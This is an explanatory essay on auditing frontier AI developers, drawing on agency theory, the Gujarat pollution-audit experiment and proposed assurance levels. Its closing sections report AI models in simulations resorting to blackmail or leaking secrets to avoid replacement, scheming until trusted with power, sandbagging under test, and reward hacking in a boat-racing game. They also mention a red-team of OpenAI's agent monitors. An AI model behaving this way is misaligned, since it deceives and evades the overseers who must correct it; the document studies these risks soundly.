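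Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, show that heavier penalties can make collusion harder to prevent. A manager facing a $1 million fine would pay an auditor up to $1 million to keep quiet. If legislators raise the fine to $10 million, he would pay up to $10 million, so keeping the auditor honest takes a larger reward or threat. This is a drawback of relying on F, the penalty in the deterrence condition. In their model, the best policy can be to use cheap internal auditors who might collude and send in expensive external ones at random.

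This research assumes that external auditors never collude, so it doesn't address the problem of an auditor hired by the company it audits. Gunther and Moore conclude from the same research that an outside firm may in effect be an internal auditor if managers choose it and it also earns a lot from advising them. On that view, most auditors of AI developers today are closer to internal than external, and someone else would have to do the random checks.

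### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors independent comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered yearly environmental audits of plants with high potential to pollute, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions on three visits a year and sent a report to the state regulator. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, less than the cost of taking and analysing all the required samples, so some auditors were presumably making figures up.

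Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For two years, 233 plants chosen at random used the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

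Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and the plant had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges visited the plants unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

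To see how honest auditing was under the old system, the researchers also repeated some readings there without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particulates, but in the repeat readings 59 per cent did. They had reported 73 per cent of plants as just inside the limit, when only 19 per cent were. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant complying.

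The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the drop did not come from attracting more honest people and is hard to explain except by incentives.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 per cent. Water pollution clearly fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the fall seems to have come from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit therefore barely rose. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty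 plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The reforms were introduced together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately and doubted that some would work alone. A plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor known to be lenient would still win more work if assignment weren't random. There is some weaker evidence about the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to plants under the old system, but something else could have changed at the same time.

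Gujarat later adopted only some of the reforms tested in the experiment. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat readings in 2012, but needed the court's permission and didn't start until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors. As of 2019, officials were still reviewing the reports at their desks, and nobody was going back to the plants. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether this version works. Two other Indian states looked at the scheme but did not change their own rules.

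The regulator in Gujarat could also act on an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Random assignment might achieve much less where a bad report has no consequence.

### Who could choose and pay AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may rubber-stamp its claims. They list other sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors and a levy on the industry, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. There is a little more evidence from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

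| Who chooses the auditor | Independence from the developer | Skill and access | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Weak, unless somebody re-checks the work | Developer can pick a specialist and may share more with a firm it trusts | Auditors gain by being lenient |
| A pool, at a fixed fee | Stronger, because the developer can't reward a good report with more work | Depends on having several qualified firms | Needs an administrator and re-checks |
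| An insurer | Strong for losses the insurer would pay | Insurer can refuse cover without access | Little interest in harm nobody can claim for |
| A public body | Strong, though officials may have political reasons to be lenient or harsh | Can have legal powers of access, but must compete for experts | Large permanent staff |

Tirole's model helps explain the appeal of having insurers hire the auditors. He notes that collusion does no harm in the exceptional case where the supervisor is willing to bear all the risk of a bad outcome. An insurer comes close to this for the losses it covers, because it would have to pay the claims if its auditor hid a risk. But a developer can look for an insurer that asks fewer questions, and an insurer that wants the premium may accept a less thorough audit.

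*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the auditing in nine high-risk fields, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in designing audits and in collecting and judging the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and officials only checked the auditors.

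Applying this pattern to AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, particularly those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security, where they have experience from other industries, and run tests that need only a model's answers. Taxes and industry fees would pay for the public work. This division is sensible, but Stein and colleagues based it on what other industries do and did not measure how well those arrangements work. Aviation is a good reason for caution, because its regulator let Boeing certify most of the 737 MAX itself.

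Changing who pays would not remove every pressure on an auditor. Non-profit evaluators that take no fee from a developer still need access to its next model, usually before release, and developers mostly grant that access voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues think this dependence may push evaluators to soften their findings. This is the problem DeAngelo described, with access in place of future fees. A legal right to see the evidence, such as the one Illinois gives its auditors, therefore makes an audit more independent as well as more thorough. The protection is incomplete if the developer can replace the auditor the following year.

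Brundage and colleagues also propose public disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Desai adds the case of a firm that reviews controls it helped design. If it found a fault, it would be criticising its own work, whoever paid for the audit.

### Too few auditors

Bramwell (2026) writes in the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". This is a slight exaggeration. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

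Suppose a thorough audit of a developer takes 20 people six months. If 300 qualified people did nothing else, they could complete 30 audits a year. That might be enough to audit each frontier developer yearly, but not to fully audit every important release, and most of these people already have other jobs. Brundage and colleagues similarly think outside organisations could soon provide basic audits for most developers, but could not immediately provide the most demanding kind if everyone asked for it.

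A shortage of auditors weakens some of the best protections for their independence. Random assignment does little if a developer has three possible auditors, and one helped build its tests and another is busy. Rotation is difficult for the same reason. A public body would have to hire from the same few hundred people, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this work alone.

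Many potential AI auditors have worked for the companies they would examine. Miles Brundage, who now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, used to work at OpenAI, as did Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. Their experience is valuable because someone who has helped release a model knows which awkward questions to ask. But former employees may have friends at the company or still own shares in it, and an auditor who hopes to be hired there may be more lenient.

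Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. A long wait would exclude those with the most recent knowledge. Auditors could instead be required to sell their shares and barred from auditing their former employer, but allowed to audit its rivals. This would probably do less damage, although the rivals might worry about protecting their secrets.

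Large accounting firms could supply more people, and they have other clients to lose. Desai points out that accountants know how to examine controls and evidence, and technical evaluators understand how models behave, but neither skill alone qualifies someone to assess a whole AI company. Joint teams would enlarge the supply of auditors faster than training new specialists, but the technical members would need to be free to publish their disagreements with the firm that held the contract.

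Repeat checks may be the most practical of the Gujarat reforms while auditors are scarce. A public body that couldn't audit every developer could still redo a random fifth of the audits that developers had paid for, or at least the most important tests in them. If each repeat check had a 75 per cent chance of exposing a concealed problem, the checks alone would create a 15 per cent chance of exposure. That would be enough to make honesty more profitable than concealment for the auditor in the earlier example, with $5 million of future profit at stake.

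This works only if exposure would cost the auditor $40 million. A non-profit with 30 staff doesn't have that much, so the main penalty would have to be a ban from further audits. With only five or six auditors in the industry, a regulator might hesitate to ban one, as prosecutors seem to have hesitated over KPMG. Training more auditors would make the threat of a ban more believable and allow more audits to be done.

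## Whether an auditor can verify what matters about an AI system

An honest auditor still needs evidence. At the furniture company, she could find the hidden refit because accountants long ago worked out how a company should record its spending and how an outsider can check the records. An auditor of an AI developer has far fewer established standards and methods to rely on. She can't get the answers to some of the most important questions from the company, because it doesn't know them.

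### What accountants can rely on

Accounting standards specify how a company must account for a deposit or an office carpet, so two competent auditors looking at the same invoice should usually agree. Frontier AI has no comparable standards. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that no audit criteria for it were universally accepted or detailed enough. The first standard for evaluators of frontier AI, AEF-1, mostly concerns their working terms, such as payment and conflicts of interest, so an evaluator can comply fully and still have no agreed answer to how safe a model must be. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a commission proposed in SB 813 would have published criteria for AI auditors, but legislators dropped the commission from the bill.

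According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, all six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, a month before their 31 January 2027 deadline for putting minimum standards for their safety controls in place. They set no date for the auditors to finish. Starting early could help if the auditors comment on the draft standards, but they would later be judging controls they had helped to shape.

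Accountants also have double-entry records. If the furniture company buys carpets for $100,000, one entry reduces its cash and another increases its furnishings. If a manager deletes one entry, the books no longer balance, so he has to falsify both, and perhaps a bank statement as well. AI developers keep less complete records. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and that poor system logs make audits harder. An auditor can't reconstruct a decision months later if nobody recorded it. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

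The closest AI counterpart to double-entry bookkeeping is compute accounting, tracking how a company uses its computing power. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. If its logs of training, testing and customer use add up to only 60 million, the auditor can ask what the chips were doing for the other 12 million. They may have been idle, or the company may have trained a model it didn't disclose. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute accounting is technically hard to do well, and they expect auditors in less demanding audits to accept the company's figures without checking them.

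Financial auditors can also seek evidence from outsiders. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an American auditing standard, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence that comes only from inside it. A newer rule (Federal Register, 2023) requires auditors to confirm cash held by a third party or look up the balance directly with an outside source. The German payments company Wirecard shows why such checks are needed. In 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash, supposedly in two Philippine banks, probably did not exist, and both banks said that Wirecard wasn't a customer.

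An AI auditor can use the same method for some facts. She could ask a cloud company how much computing power a developer rented, or ask an outside laboratory whether it ran a test that the developer mentions in a system card. But no third party holds a record of a model's capabilities the way a bank holds a record of an account balance. The closest she can get to outside confirmation is to repeat the developer's tests herself.

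Accountants use a threshold to decide which errors are material. They often start from about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit and worry less about errors below that. This works because they can measure almost everything in money, whereas AI failures have no common unit. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a thousand shops does less harm than one that explains once how to grow a dangerous virus. Experts also disagree on how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new audit.

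### Auditing before the standards exist

Illinois will require audits anyway. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". NetChoice, a trade association that lobbies for internet companies, told legislators before the vote that no such standards or practices exist for frontier safety. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) adds that there is no established method for such an audit and no way to certify an auditor, yet the state could fine companies for failing to comply. The bill, as it stood in May, banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. NetChoice objected that the bill did not define the word, and asked whether a 0.1 or 0.01 per cent chance would be reasonable. It argued that an auditor who had to judge this could only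 produce "theater", and that the state should first study whether such audits were possible.

NetChoice has an obvious interest in this, but its description of the field is close to that of Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits. The two sides disagree about what to do.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) replies that the audits don't start until 2028 and that the requirement will push people to develop standards and train auditors. History gives this some support. Parliament required company audits in 1844, when the auditor was often just a shareholder, and detailed accounting standards came many decades later. If regulators wait for standards, a disaster can also happen first. American drug companies had to get approval for new medicines only after a form of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

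The NYU centre also replies that the Illinois audit is modest, since the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe or the safeguards are good enough. That is a sound answer to the charge that the audit is impossible, but in giving it the centre concedes much of what NetChoice said about measuring safety. The answer also holds only if developers make definite promises in their safety frameworks. The centre quotes a framework that doesn't: "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't find a breach of that, because the developer complies whether or not it asks anyone.

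Standards that develop from practice may also end up covering whatever auditors find easy to check, as Michael Power would expect. Auditors of catastrophic risk will hopefully have very few catastrophes to learn from, so they may learn how to check a log long before they learn which safeguards work.

### When the developer doesn't know either

Agency theory assumes that the agent knows something the principal doesn't. The hotel manager, for example, had read booking enquiries that the owner hadn't seen. Suppose instead that the owner wants to know whether the hotel's roof would survive the worst storm in a century. The manager doesn't know either, so she couldn't find out by reading all his files, paying him more or threatening to dismiss him. She needs an engineer to test the beams.

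Frontier developers often have a limited understanding of their own systems. They train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, rather than by writing the rules it will follow, and they discover much of what it can do only by testing it afterwards. Brundage and colleagues treat this limited understanding as a separate problem from developers' incentive to play down the risks. They add that the most capable systems tend to be the least understood, because they are new.

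Undisclosed test results and missing tests need different remedies. If a developer's tests show that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon and the developer keeps quiet, an auditor can read the results and report them. If the developer never ran such a test, the auditor can report the gap, but someone still has to recruit biologists, design a test and run it. This research takes different people, more time and more money than checking a company's files.

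Outsiders may be better at some of this research than the developer. They may know more about weapons or fraud, and they are less likely to share the assumptions of the people who built the model. If an auditor with several clients finds a weakness at one developer, she can look for it at the others, as far as her duty of confidentiality allows. According to *Trust but Verify*, California's frontier AI law is meant to produce new evidence about the risks as well as to check companies' claims.

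A developer can also benefit from testing very little, because it might then truthfully state that it knows of no serious danger and rely on the Illinois Act's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor can object that the tests were too weak to make the statement reasonable, but to do so she needs some idea of what adequate tests would have been, and the field hasn't agreed on that.

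In accounting, an auditor can learn much of what matters from an honest manager. The manager of the furniture company, for example, knows what he spent on carpets. An AI developer, however, can tell an auditor everything it knows and still be badly wrong about its model.

### What an auditor can verify

An auditor is best able to verify claims about particular past events. A developer might claim that it tested a certain version of a model on 3 March, that the safety team approved the release before launch, or that a filter was switched on all month. Such events leave records. The auditor can compare the logs with the minutes, interview the people involved and repeat some of the tests. She can also check whether the model on sale is the one the company tested, by comparing statistical patterns in their answers.

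Claims about what a model can't do are harder to verify. A single success proves that a model can write working attack software, but fifty failures don't prove that it can't, because the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have performed worse because it was being tested. An auditor can at least report exactly how much effort went into the testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest wording for a basic audit that states the type of access and the length of testing, three weeks, and concludes only that the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

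No auditor can yet verify that a model is safe in every use. Even for a single, well-defined kind of failure, testing supports a weaker conclusion than a reader might expect. Suppose an assistant must never reveal one customer's data to another. An auditor runs 3,000 independent trials and it never does. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through all the trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

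(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001.

If the assistant failed more than about 0.1 per cent of the time, the auditor would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. She can therefore report, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But if people use the assistant a million times a day, a rate just below the limit would mean nearly 1,000 leaks a day, and her result can't rule that out. To bring the limit down to one leak a day, she would need about three million clean trials.

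This also assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor wrote 100 requests and reworded each one 30 times, and the rewording made no difference to how the assistant behaved, she would in effect have run only 100 trials. The limit would then be about 3 per cent, or 30,000 leaks a day.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose the auditor tested only in English, but 1 per cent of requests come in a language in which the assistant fails one time in five. Those 10,000 requests a day would cause 2,000 leaks, twice her supposed maximum, even if the assistant had passed every one of her trials. Attackers are a worse problem because they look for requests that fail and can share any they find. Security firms deal with this through penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system by any route they can think of. This finds weaknesses that random trials would miss, but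 it doesn't produce a failure rate, because nobody knows how many weaknesses the experts overlooked.

A developer can add a second safeguard, such as a filter that catches 99 leaks in 100. This would cut 1,000 leaks a day to 10 if the filter fails independently of the assistant. But if the odd phrasing that causes the assistant to leak also gets the leak past the filter, the number might hardly fall, so the auditor has to test the two together.

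An auditor could also sample real conversations after the release. She wouldn't have to guess how people use the system, but this raises privacy questions. Experts disagree about how much it would help. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research laboratory Transluce, as objecting that sampling random conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

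### How much an auditor needs to see

Black-box access lets an auditor send requests to a model and read the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some normally hidden information, such as samples of the training and testing logs. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted, and its internal activity as it produces an answer. The auditor may also need a version without safeguards, to find out how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed them. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have.

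Besides examining the model, an auditor needs incident reports, release records and conversations with staff to judge how a company makes decisions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". But an auditor with a desk at the company and friends among its staff may find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls such an arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

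For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) had three weeks' access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff. They found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI was using on 21 July to monitor its own AI agents. An outsider with a customer account could hardly have discovered these weaknesses.

Developers worry that deep access will leak their secrets. To reduce that risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or on its monitored laptops, as buyers' advisers sometimes do before a merger. Another approach uses protected hardware, which lets the auditor test a model without copying it and hides the tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model on them. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this method with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

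### Four levels of assurance

Desai warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. The estimates of when each level would be feasible date from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What she could still miss | When feasible |
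|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly black-box access to one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company hides | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, detailed safety documents, interviews across the company | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
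| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

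The dates for the top two levels assume large investments starting soon. At the time of writing, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits, though they concede that some other fields wouldn't call work at this level an audit. They intend AAL-4 for purposes such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

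They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a frontier developer, so a shortage of skilled people and the company's reluctance to open its files are probably bigger obstacles than money. An Illinois auditor could perhaps reach AAL-2 with the access the Act gives her, if the developer pays for enough of her time.

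Higher levels also cover more of the company. A developer has many versions of its models, and an auditor who examines only the public chatbot may approve it while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The auditor could also miss weak security. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, and a thief who took a model's weights could run it without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested.

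Higher levels protect an auditor more against deception than against ignorance. They mainly give her better reason to believe what the company tells her and leave it fewer ways to hide something. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques, the methods for making a model behave as its developer intends, among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3. More access helps researchers look for such weaknesses but doesn't guarantee that they will find them.

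### Why findings expire

A company's accounts for last year still describe that year, whatever the company does next. But people want an AI audit mainly for what it implies about the system they will use tomorrow, and the developer may have changed that system by then. The developer can do this without changing the model itself, by rewriting the standing instructions, loosening a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose an auditor finds that an assistant can't move a customer's money without permission, because it has no access to bank accounts. If the developer adds a payment tool a week later, people can no longer rely on that finding, even though it was accurate when the auditor made it.

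Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards in use, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Aviation already has a similar rule. An organisation must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues, like Gomez and colleagues, would combine regular audits of governance with special reviews, but they also want software to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously.

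Someone still has to decide which changes to a system invalidate an audit finding. If every change did, few findings would last a week, but if only large changes did, a developer could transform the system in small steps. Suppose a new audit is required whenever an update raises a model's score on a test of hacking ability by at least ten points. Six updates of four points each would raise the score by 24 points without triggering an audit. Measuring from the last audited version instead of the last update would trigger one at the third update, but would still miss changes that no existing test measures.

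The auditor must also learn that a change has happened. If she waits for the developer to tell her, she is relying on its word again. Automatic alerts would be better, but they require a lasting connection to the company's systems. In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of frontier AI were still one-off, and that companies frequently updated their systems without letting the assessors examine them again.

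## Whether corporate theory fits when the AI system is the agent

People who apply agency theory to AI often confuse the claim that a developer or deployer acts for others, such as investors, customers or the public, with the claim that the AI system itself acts for its developer or user. Either claim can be true without the other, and they require different kinds of audit.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a shopper who asks an AI agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The company is disloyal to the shopper, and the agent does what the company wants. An auditor could find the problem by reading the company's contract with the seller.

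Now suppose there is no deal. The company trained the software to find good prices quickly, and the software buys the first item it finds under $500. Nobody at the company chose this or knows about it. An auditor could read every contract and interview every employee without learning of it, so she would have to test the software.

### Why an AI system might count as an agent

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the second case is also a principal-agent problem. Its main example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't specified what to sell, to whom or how, so the software has to decide, much as the hotel manager does when a pipe bursts. The user can't easily tell beforehand whether the software is capable of the task, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it made the money honestly. The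 software may also pass some of the work to other AI agents that the user never chose.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) extend the argument to teams in which one AI system divides a task among several others. They think the theory applies whenever the subordinate system has information that its supervisor can't easily get and the two have different goals.

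The first condition is easy to meet. A subordinate system may have read thousands of pages that the supervisor hasn't, and the supervisor can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Nobody can yet read most of a model's internal calculations, and the model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

To argue that an AI system's goals can conflict with its principal's, Rauba and colleagues rely on research into "scheming", in which the system covertly pursues a goal its principal doesn't share. In simulations by Anthropic, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Rauba and colleagues fit scheming into Arrow's two categories. They treat it as hidden action when a system is already secretly working against its principal, and as hidden information when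 a system behaves well until people trust it with more power.

Economists' models assume agents who consistently pursue their own interests, and AI systems may not. Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption suits AI systems better than it suits people, because developers train them to optimise an objective. But a system trained to score well doesn't necessarily pursue one stable aim afterwards. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, cite research in which the same model behaved differently when researchers merely reworded a request. The hotel manager's preference for short hours is much easier to predict. The theory therefore describes the hidden information well, but its predictions of what an AI system will do with that information are less reliable.

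### Why the law might look only at the maker

The opposing view is that an AI system is a product, and the law should deal only with the people and companies behind it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, takes this position and treats computer programs as instruments of their users. Kolt notes that the *Restatement* adds the words "at present" and that legal scholars disagree about its position.

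Riedl and Desai explain why software doesn't fit the legal definition of an agent well. A legal agent has to agree to act for the principal, and software can't consent. A legal agent is also responsible for exceeding the authority he was given. If you authorise someone to spend $100 on posting a document and he spends $150, he may owe you the other $50, but software has no money to repay you.

According to Gabison and Xian, many scholars want courts to treat AI failures like defects in any other product. Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm caused by a defect however careful it was. The usual argument is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. A shopper can't inspect an AI agent for faults or repair any he found.

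Treating software as a legal agent could also help companies avoid liability. A principal generally isn't liable for what an agent does beyond the agent's authority, so a company might argue that it never authorised its software's worst actions. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers, suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

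Strict liability has its own difficulties, because developers can't foresee every use of their systems, and a business that gives an AI agent unlimited access to its bank account is partly to blame for what follows. Gabison and Xian think that as AI systems become more autonomous, the rules for services may suit them better than the rules for products. Both sets of rules hold a person or a company liable. Under the rules for services, a business would be liable if it chose or supervised its AI agent carelessly, and perhaps also for the agent's mistakes, as employers are for their employees' mistakes.

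The product view is persuasive about who should compensate victims, but it doesn't remove the economic problem. A developer that must pay for everything its AI system does wrong still has to find out what the system does, and liability gives it a stronger reason to do so.

### Tools that work on managers

Shareholders have several ways to influence a manager, and most of them rely on something that he wants or fears.

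| Tool | What it relies on | Does an AI system meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The agent wants money | No |
| Dismissal | The agent wants to keep the job | Not by default, though switching the system off stops further harm |
| Reputation | The agent has a name and a career to protect | No, but its developer has a name to protect |
| Legal liability | The agent has property or freedom to lose | No |
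| Duty of loyalty | The agent has agreed to put the principal first, and a court can enforce this | No, though developers can train a system to behave loyally |
| Monitoring | The principal can check the work for less than it would cost to do it | Sometimes |

Rauba and colleagues illustrate incentive pay with a gold miner whose effort the owner can't see. The miner finds either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold, and his chance of the larger find is two in three if he works hard and one in three if he shirks. A $100 bonus for a large find is just enough to make him work, and it raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants the money. Developers also speak of "rewarding" a model in training, but that reward is a score the training program uses to adjust the model's parameters, not something the model can spend.

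A developer could try to build an AI system that cares about money. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Threats of dismissal carry a similar risk, because a system that values staying in operation might respond by hiding its mistakes or, as in Anthropic's simulations, by blackmailing someone.

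Incentives may also address the wrong problem. Kolt observes that when a chief executive harms shareholders, the cause is often disloyalty, whereas when an AI system causes harm, it is often because the system couldn't do the task. For example, a customer service chatbot that misstates company policy needs better information, which incentives wouldn't provide.

Monitoring transfers best of the six tools. An AI system can record every step it takes, and an auditor can give identical copies of it the same task a thousand times, which a human manager would not accept. The difficulty is the effort needed to understand the results. A user who needs six hours to check work he could have done in five gains nothing by delegating it. Companies can use other AI systems to check the work, but those systems can also fail.

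### Instructions with gaps

Economists have long known that a contract can't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this to the objectives that developers give AI systems. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every possible action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every circumstance, writing them all down would cost too much, and a court couldn't verify some of them. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

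Developers face the same limits when they write a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle and hit targets, and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps between the reward and the intended goal are routine and mostly unavoidable, rather than the result of carelessness.

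People cope with gaps in contracts because they share a background of law and custom. A court would probably read the pea contract as requiring edible peas, and most farmers would assume this without asking. A person told to score points in a race would know that people generally want to finish races, but the boat's training supplied no such background.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note that the hotel manager arrived with wishes of his own, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle their goals should match. They conflict when the written reward differs from what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it does well by its own reward at people's expense, as the boat did. A "strongly strategic" system might manipulate people or rewrite its own reward. Agency theory is useful even for weakly strategic systems, so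 it is relevant whether or not AI systems have desires or a wish to survive.

Gaps in the reward are a problem for auditors too, because audit criteria have the same gaps. An auditor who compared the boat's behaviour with its written reward would have found full compliance. To find the fault, she would have needed to know what the game was for.

### What happens to work that nobody measures

An accurate reward can also do damage if it covers only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

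Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is content to work eight hours a day, and spends five on basic skills and three on discussion, as the school asks. The school then offers a bonus that works out to $10 for each hour of test drill. Drill and discussion tire her equally, so if she cares only about money and tiredness, she will spend all eight hours on drill. The school can't correct this with a matching bonus for good discussions, because it can't measure how good they are.

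Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in cases like this a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even when the school can measure test scores perfectly. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention. An employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Rewards for test scores can also corrupt the measurement. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

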